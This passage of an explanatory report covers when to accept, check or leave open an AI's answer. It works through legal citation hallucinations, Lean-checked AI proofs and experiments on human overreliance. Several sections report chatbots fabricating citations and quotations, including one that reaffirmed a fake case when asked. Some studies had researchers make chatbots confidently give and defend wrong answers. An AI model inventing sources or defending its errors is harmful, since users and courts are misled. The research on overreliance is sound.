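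The answer key was not perfect either. Clinicians reviewed 71 records from the wider collection and corrected 13 of the diagnoses. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would sometimes have been marked wrong. That could affect both scores but is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap. The simulation could also generate test results that were missing from a record, so some of the findings were never observed in the patient. The study measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether the treatment was safe or the patient recovered.

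In April 2026, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In some of the experiments, the model diagnosed real emergency cases at three points between triage and admission. Doctors had already treated these patients, so the study tested the model's judgement but not the effect of following its advice.

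Inc. Russia reports that Google has already tested its AMIE system during real urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions, and when the two differ, they will need an independent way to tell which was right.

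## Deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or leave the question open

Even a reliable AI system is sometimes wrong, but you can often check its answer before acting on it. Whether it's worth checking depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. You may not need to phone a shop to confirm its opening hours, even if you slightly doubt the answer, but it may be worth looking up a citation that is almost certainly right.

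### The cost rule

You can make the decision in five steps:

1. Estimate *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, from a checked sample of the system's answers to similar questions.
2. Estimate *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer, including losses to other people.
3. Find out what checks are available, and estimate the cost *c* of each, including your time.
4. Estimate *s*, the expected cost of leaving the question open.
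5. Choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

If you accept the answer without checking, you lose *L* with probability *p*, so your expected loss is *pL*. A perfect check finds every error in time to avoid the loss, but you pay for it whether or not there is an error. It is worth making when

*c* < *pL*.

Most checks miss some errors. If a check catches a fraction *d* of them and raises no false alarms, you pay *c* and still face an expected loss of (1 − *d*)*pL* from the errors it misses. That is better than accepting the answer unchecked when

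*c* < *dpL*.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure takes a few seconds, but *d* may be close to zero, as Schwartz found when he asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*.

You can also suspend judgement, which means declining to form a belief because you don't know enough.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the answer | *pL* |
| Check it, then act on the result | *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL* |
| Leave the question open | *s* |

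The middle row assumes that a check which exposes an error also gives you the right answer. Phoning a shop does this, but if you look up a court case and find that it doesn't exist, you still have to find another case or do without one, which also counts against checking.

### Three cases

#### A shop's opening hours

A chatbot tells you that a hardware shop is open until six. It gets 5% of such answers wrong, a wasted trip would cost you $10, and phoning the shop would take about $1 of your time. The expected loss from accepting the answer is $0.50, which is less than the $1 for phoning, so accepting it is better. Phoning would be worthwhile if the error rate were above 10%, as it might be on a public holiday, or if the shop were so far away that a wasted trip would cost more than $20.

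The system's expressed confidence matters here only if it changes *p*. The two imaginary assistants described earlier are each right 80% of the time. One always sounds certain, so its confident answers are wrong 20% of the time. Accepting one has an expected loss of $2, so it is better to phone every time. The other is wrong in 5% of its confident answers and about 42% of its hedged ones, so it is better to accept the confident answers and phone about the rest. Over 100 answers, this would cost you about $70, compared with $100 for phoning every time. You could save that $30 only if someone had already tested whether the assistant's confidence was informative.

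#### A legal citation

A lawyer's chatbot gets 2% of its citations wrong. Filing a wrong one costs $5,000, and checking one costs $5. The expected loss from an unchecked citation is $100, so the lawyer should check. Even if only 0.2% of the citations were wrong, the expected loss would be $10 and checking would still be worthwhile.

A longer document is also more likely to contain an error. If a brief has 60 citations and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 70%. Checking all 60 costs $300.

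#### A chair at an auction

A dealer is considering a bid on a chair that a chatbot has identified as the work of a well-known maker, and bidding closes in two minutes. At the current price, the dealer would make $300 if the chatbot is right and lose $2,000 if it is wrong. A specialist could examine the chair tomorrow, but that would be too late.

Suppose the chatbot gets 20% of such identifications wrong. The expected loss from accepting its answer is $400. If the dealer leaves the question open and doesn't bid, she misses a $300 profit in the 80% of cases where the chatbot is right, so *s* is $240. This is less than the expected loss, so she should not bid. If the error rate were 10%, the expected loss would be $200 and *s* would be $270, so she should bid. The two options break even at an error rate of about 13%.

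The dealer can bid without believing that the chair is genuine, because a bid can be worth making even when she is unsure. She may also be able to reduce the stakes. If the auction house takes back wrongly attributed furniture, a mistake costs her only the shipping.

Leaving a question open does very little harm when no decision depends on the answer. Someone who asks why a distant relative emigrated in 1890 can write "unknown" in the family history and avoid passing an invented reason on to the grandchildren.

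### When the error rate is unknown

These cases assumed a known error rate. Someone who has checked a few answers and found no mistakes has only an upper bound on that rate, *u*. If *uL* is less than *c*, the answer is probably not worth checking, because the true expected loss is probably lower than *uL*. If *uL* is more than *c*, checking might or might not be worthwhile, and a cautious user will check.

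| Answers checked, with no errors | Upper bound on *p*, at 95% | Shop's hours | Legal citation | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Check | Check | Don't bid |
| 10 | About 26% | Check | Check | Don't bid |
| 60 | About 5% | Accept | Check | Bid |
| 300 | About 1% | Accept | Check | Bid |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Accept | Break even | Bid |

With an untested system, the cautious choice is to check the shop's hours and the citation, and not to bid. After sixty clean checks, it is reasonable to accept the shop's hours unchecked and to bid. The citation is still worth checking, because a check costs $5 and even a 1% error rate would mean an expected loss of $50. To get the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1%, a law firm would need about 3,000 clean checks, which would cost $15,000. Skipping a later check would then save $5 but risk an expected loss of up to $5, so the firm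 would have no clear gain from the testing.

Using the upper bound can lead to too much checking, because the true error rate is probably lower. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean checks. After ten clean checks the estimate is about 8%, so the expected loss on the shop's hours is $0.83, and the phone call that seemed worthwhile under the upper bound isn't worth making.

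The best estimate is more useful for small, frequent decisions, because you can absorb an occasional loss and the savings add up. The upper bound is safer when a loss would ruin you. Both figures apply only if the new question is like the ones in the sample.

### What makes checking cheap or expensive

Checking an answer takes little effort when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. A lawyer may spend hours looking for a case that supports an argument, but needs only a minute to find out whether a case with a given citation exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Citation Lookup, a free tool for this run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The project also lets developers check every citation in a brief at once against a collection of more than 18 million citations.

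The lookup is an imperfect check, because it doesn't show whether a case supports the lawyer's point. Hicks matches four kinds of error to the checks that catch them:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free citation lookup |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A court has since overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
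| The argument concedes too much or leaves out a strong point | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Suppose half of the chatbot's bad citations are to invented cases and half are to real cases that don't support the point. The $5 lookup then catches half of the errors, and it is still worth doing because *dpL* is $50. About 1% of the citations that pass will be wrong, so the expected loss on each citation that passes is about $50. If reading the case costs $30 of the lawyer's time and catches the remaining errors, it is also worth doing. If nine in ten bad citations were to invented cases, the expected loss after the lookup would be only about $10. Reading would then cost more than it saved, but lawyers would still have a professional duty to do it.

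A check can also miss an error by testing the wrong detail. Anthropic's lawyers missed Claude's error in *Concord v. Anthropic*, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Confirming only that the link worked would not have exposed it.

Checking an answer with another AI tool may take little effort, but someone has to establish how many errors that tool catches. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieved documents before answering. Newer tools may hallucinate less.

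Some answers take an expert a day to check. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether she can safely remove a wall, and an engineer would charge $1,000 to check the answer. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a mistake would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $2,500, so she should hire the engineer. If she asks which of two kinds of insulation will save more money, and a wrong choice would cost $2,000, the expected loss is only $100, so she should accept the answer or leave the question open. Users depend more on the system's tested record when individual answers are more expensive to check.

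Users can sometimes make an answer easier to check by asking, for example, for a quotation with a page number or for code with a set of tests.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians have an unusually good way to make an answer checkable, which is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted rules. This addresses what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

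In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems have no fast solution. Both companies published proofs in ordinary language and in Lean, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and each condition involves at most three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in time proportional to 2<sup>ε*n*</sup>. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH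 is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>.

The exponent grows more slowly than *n*. For any positive ε, it is smaller than ε*n* once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and verified it in Lean the next day. The model's confidence doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Khaitan and colleagues tested a system on open conjectures and found it badly overconfident about which ones it could solve, but that overconfidence doesn't weaken its nine checked proofs.

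Readers don't have to trust the company either. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, about an earlier result, that anyone can run the check on a published Lean proof. Formalising and verifying that proof took OpenAI a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, but this work only has to be done once, and every later reader benefits from it.

#### What readers still have to trust

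A reader has to trust that Lean's checker works and that the proof has no extra assumptions or steps marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. These are fairly easy to confirm. Deciding whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim takes more judgement.

For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, someone has to read the Lean definitions of a 3-SAT formula, an algorithm and its running time. If the definitions let a single step do unlimited work, an algorithm could solve 3-SAT in one step. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would not apply to real computers. Reading the definitions takes expertise, but much less than following the whole proof.

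The formal statement can also differ from the published one. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the paper's exact bound could not rely on that Lean check.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean check of a theorem doesn't establish that the accompanying written proof is correct. In one simple example, they gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof that passed the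 check.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. Another estimate has a different bound and argument in Lean. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A mathematician can therefore rely on the main theorem, but should check an intermediate result separately before using it.

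People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct theorem. The new running time describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat the best existing methods for general 3-SAT below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form if researchers assume an older conjecture from 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms, although a *WIRED* headline called decades of research "irrelevant".

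The written proof may remain hard to understand. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but found it very hard to learn from. This difficulty doesn't matter much to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that the thought process behind a solution is often worth more than the solution (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

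There is some evidence that formal checking screens out errors. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and later withdrew three, none of which had Lean proofs. But Lean can verify only what someone can state formally, so it can't confirm that a shop is open or that a judge wrote a particular opinion.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

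Lawyers can look up a citation in about a minute, yet courts keep finding fabricated ones. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

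In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer who had used Claude to write a brief in a personal injury case. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

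The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer much more worried about the rest of the brief. A few invented quotations in a draft suggest that *p* is far above 2%, and he had no evidence that Claude could find its own mistakes. He told the court that he had believed the output was accurate.

#### What the mistakes cost

The Louisiana lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. The penalty in *Mata* was $5,000. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Clients can lose far more, as the client did in the *Flycatcher* default judgment. By contrast, Charlotin lists an Australian appeal in which a man representing himself cited fictitious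 cases and lost, but paid no penalty.

A fine is only part of *L*, so a lawyer who counts only his own fine will check too little. Charlotin told AFP, in the article The Straits Times carried, that lawyers can still win on the merits after such a mistake, but their credibility is in tatters. New York judge Linda Kevins pointed out that invented cases also waste the opponent's and the court's time and may harm the reputations of the judges named in them.

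Even a selfish lawyer should usually look up the citation. Suppose he expects the other side or the judge to notice only one bad citation in ten. With a 2% error rate and a $5,000 penalty, his expected loss is $10 per unchecked citation, still twice the cost of the lookup.

#### Why the count gives no error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on how many filings contain AI-generated citations, how often those citations are false, and how often people file them without noticing. A court must also mention the problem in a decision, and Charlotin must find that decision. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for ten cases, finds that three don't exist and deletes them, the chatbot's 30% error rate doesn't affect the count.

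The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives reasons to think the database misses many cases. Many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, and courts don't mention every one that someone notices. Most US decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are often hard to find online.

The total number of AI-assisted filings is unknown too. Charlotin logged 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. That would be about 4% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.04% of a million. Neither percentage would be the error rate per citation, since one filing may contain dozens of citations.

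Charlotin's quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth-quarter total had reached 117 when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the totals would also fall if lawyers checked more often or judges stopped remarking on a familiar problem. The latest totals may also rise as he finds more decisions.

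He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the database can't show whether he is. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings, including citations that no opponent or judge had questioned.

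## How people behave when a confident AI is wrong

Researchers can measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes by running experiments in which they know the right answers and arrange for the AI to give wrong ones. Court decisions can't provide this rate because they include only some of the invented citations that lawyers failed to catch. In several recent experiments, people accepted most of the wrong answers they saw.

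### Film questions that an AI gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether having an AI to consult makes people less willing to suspend judgement. In five experiments, the researchers gave a total of 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details online, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time, and didn't tell participants its name.

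Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers treated blank replies, random typing and replies like "I don't know" as declining. They counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using answers saved from the first one. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult the saved answers declined 3%.

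Studies 2 to 4 also measured how many questions people got right, and paid some participants for accuracy.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
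| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 30 and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI had an average confidence of 76 and got 10% right. If the ratings are probabilities, people working alone were well calibrated on average, and people with AI were overconfident by 66 points.

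Among unpaid participants in Study 2, 55% of responses were wrong without AI and 89% were wrong with it. About half of this increase came from fewer "I don't know" responses and half from fewer right answers, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed.

Many participants probably copied the AI's answers. The researchers had saved three AI answers to each question and showed one at random. Two of the 18 saved answers happened to match the answer key, which accepts "green" for the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and "white" for the *Beckham* uniform. Someone who copied the main point of every answer would have got about 11% right on average, and unpaid participants with AI got between 7% and 11%.

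### Payment and unrequested advice

In the paid groups, each right answer earned 10 cents, each wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. The average payoff over six questions is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, multiplied by 60 cents.

| Experiment | Average payoff without AI | Average payoff with AI | Attempted answers that were right, without AI | Attempted answers that were right, with AI |
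|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | −7 cents | −38 cents | 42% | 18% |
| Study 3 | −3 cents | −36 cents | 45% | 17% |
| Study 4 | −4 cents | −39 cents | 45% | 15% |

Every group would have done better on average by declining all six questions. People without AI answered a little too often, and people with AI lost five to eleven times as much.

These payoffs assume that the researchers scored correctness over all six questions, not just the ones a participant attempted. They appear to have done so, because scoring only attempted questions would have left anyone who declined all six without a score, and their analyses of correctness cover virtually the same people as their analyses of declining. Even if they scored only attempted questions, people without AI would have lost only about 16 cents, less than half of what people with AI lost.

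Payment made people with AI somewhat more careful. In Study 2, paid participants asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.9 questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment before every question, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Paid participants also got more questions right, although the researchers didn't record whether participants had looked up answers elsewhere.

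In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in many search engines. The results were almost the same as in Study 3, which isn't very surprising, because unpaid participants in Study 3 had already requested advice on 88% of the questions. But the results show that the effect isn't limited to people who choose to consult an AI.

Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that having AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. In Study 3, for example, payment increased declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that AI and payment act largely independently, but this conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage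 points. Payment multiplied the rate of declining by about 1.3 without AI and by more than four with it, so its relative effect was larger with AI, the opposite of the prediction.

### What the film experiments can't show

These experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose both the questions and the model to produce errors. They also don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, that may be an improvement, since someone with a reliable source has less reason to decline to answer.

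The experiments also didn't include a human adviser, so a mistaken friend might have had the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved their estimates only about a third of the way towards other people's advice. But Sah and colleagues found that people without feedback moved almost all the way towards a confident human adviser's estimate. Colombatto and Fleming compared advice from an algorithm and a person, and found that the algorithm changed more minds, though only in a simple visual task.

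It is also unclear why people mostly stopped declining to answer. They may have trusted the AI, or its fluent answer may have made them feel that they knew enough. They may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the AI's answer because it appeared in the survey. Payment should have discouraged people from answering just to please the researchers, but paid participants still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions.

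### Cognitive surrender

The film questions test memory, which people can't improve by thinking harder. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that people can solve by reasoning. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

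The study included three main experiments and a small supplementary sample, with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant got seven puzzles. One group in the first experiment worked alone, and everyone else could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least six of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the assistant confidently give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

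The first experiment took place in a laboratory, where 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant.

| | Without AI | AI gives the right answer | AI gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegating part of a task while still thinking about the result, as someone does with a calculator. However, the experiment recorded people's answers, not how hard they thought, so some participants may have examined the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

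The 79.8% figure also overstates how much the wrong advice changed people's answers. The AI made an error that people tend to make anyway, so some participants would have given the same answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles. If the wrong advice affected only those puzzles, it lowered accuracy on them by about 27 percentage points.

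These participants were poor at filtering out false answers, which Adam Carter's defence of default trust in ChatGPT relied on users to do. If an AI is right half the time, and people accept 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, about 54% of the answers they accept are right, compared with 50% if they believed everything.

Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

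#### Time limits, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, participants who used the AI at least twice got 71.3% right when its answers were right, which was better than participants did with neither AI nor a time limit. When its answers were wrong, they got 12.1% right, much worse than participants did under the time limit without AI.

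In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. If the AI were right half the time, about 62% of the answers they accepted would be right.

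This is a real improvement, but the same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one produced it. The feedback probably mattered, since it showed them that the AI made mistakes. Even so, they followed more than half of its wrong answers.

In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second and third experiments, participants who rarely consulted the AI did about as well as people without it.

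### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Expertise and training in how AI works might each protect people from an AI's mistakes. A randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 tested whether wrong AI advice makes doctors with both worse at diagnosis when they are free to ignore it. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

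NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who got the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

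In the trial, wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than correct advice, even though the doctors had taken a training course. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether those who got wrong advice did worse than they would have without it. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have helped the doctors without fully protecting them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

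| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Ten correct suggestions would be weak evidence of reliability even if they were a random sample, and the researchers had arranged these to make the system look good.

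### Chatbots that represent an organisation

People may also trust a chatbot because it is on the website of their airline, hospital or employer, and they can reasonably assume that the organisation stands behind its answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

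Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice errors in such systems. They distinguish three behaviours that studies often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can be sceptical but too busy to check, or can check and still miss the error.

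All 18 listed studies examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as AI-assisted search and quizzes, because few researchers have studied organisations' chatbots in real settings. Nobody yet knows whether people scrutinise a company's chatbot less than they would an ordinary web search.

Blanchard and colleagues also warn against using satisfaction as a measure of good judgement. In one study they reviewed, people choosing a car preferred using an AI search tool even when they made less accurate decisions with it. In another, members of the public who had an AI's help identified medical conditions less often than the AI did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary resources. People can therefore fail to benefit from an AI's knowledge, as well as believe its mistakes.

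### Signs of overreliance on the screen

Recording people's actions can show what they do between reading an answer and using it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

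The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them. For example, the chatbot changed the article's explanation of sneezing to say that a sneeze flushed out cells instead of particles. The researchers measured overreliance in the article and trip tasks by the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's finished work, and in the ranking task by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

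A computer program grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups that went with high or low overreliance. They found five patterns:

- **Copying.** People who relied heavily on the chatbot while planning the trip copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
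- **Reading the task.** People with low overreliance often read the task carefully before they turned to the chatbot.
- **Going back to the answer.** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's list for each item. Others read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Editing.** People with low overreliance changed specific passages of their summaries, while others scrolled through the page and pasted long blocks of text.
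- **Hesitating.** Some people with high overreliance paused for a long time and typed and deleted questions to the chatbot, but then accepted its answer.

The last pattern shows that doubt alone isn't enough. These people seem to have suspected a problem, but they asked the chatbot about it, which would only have reaffirmed its errors. Schwartz made the same mistake in *Mata* when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

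The patterns are correlations from a small sample, mostly students, and the conditions encouraged copying. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without one. Copying a paragraph is also sensible when the paragraph is right, so an employer who monitored staff for frequent pasting would catch people using a good system efficiently along with those repeating its mistakes.

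### What people do in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 98,007 real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, which users had either shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. A language model labelled how users reacted to each answer in their next message. Some checked the answer, for example by asking for a source or writing "Are you sure?", while others challenged it by pointing out an error or proposing a different answer. The rest carried on without doing either, which the researchers call accepting.

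In 368,644 replies to checkable answers, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time and accepted it 71.3% of the time. The researchers didn't know which answers were right, so the 71.3% doesn't measure overreliance. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers were wrong and users questioned 287 of the 1,000. If they chose at random, they would question about 14 of the wrong answers and accept the other 36. If they recognized every error, they would question all 50.

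Some people who seem to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere, for example by searching in another window. But asking a chatbot whether it is sure counts as checking, though it may not expose an error. The study also leaves out answers that got no reply, including the last one in each conversation, which may be the one the user acted on.

Most answers gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, reports, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Biswas and Lin estimate that about a third of the answers counted as appeals to authority were misclassified, and the datasets may have lost some links. Even so, the answers in these records appealed to authority far more often than they linked to a source.

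Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, but 5.2% of those that began with a request for help with writing. One likely reason is that code that doesn't run gives the user immediate feedback, unlike a false statement in an essay.

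#### Where the laboratory and real use agree

In both settings, people usually accept an AI's answer without visibly checking it, though some are far more sceptical than others. Feedback also seems to matter in both. Participants who learned after each puzzle whether they were right rejected more of the AI's errors, and users questioned chatbots most often about technical problems, where failures tend to be noticeable.

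The studies can't be used to confirm each other's findings on how often people accept wrong answers, which is the most important figure. Experimenters know which answers are wrong, but they set the number of errors themselves. Real conversations contain naturally occurring errors that nobody has marked.

One trial with real patients found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written by doctors with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted PreA's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if PreA mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. Nobody had planted errors in PreA's assessments, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors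 would have responded to a wrong one.

### Reasonable deference or overreliance?

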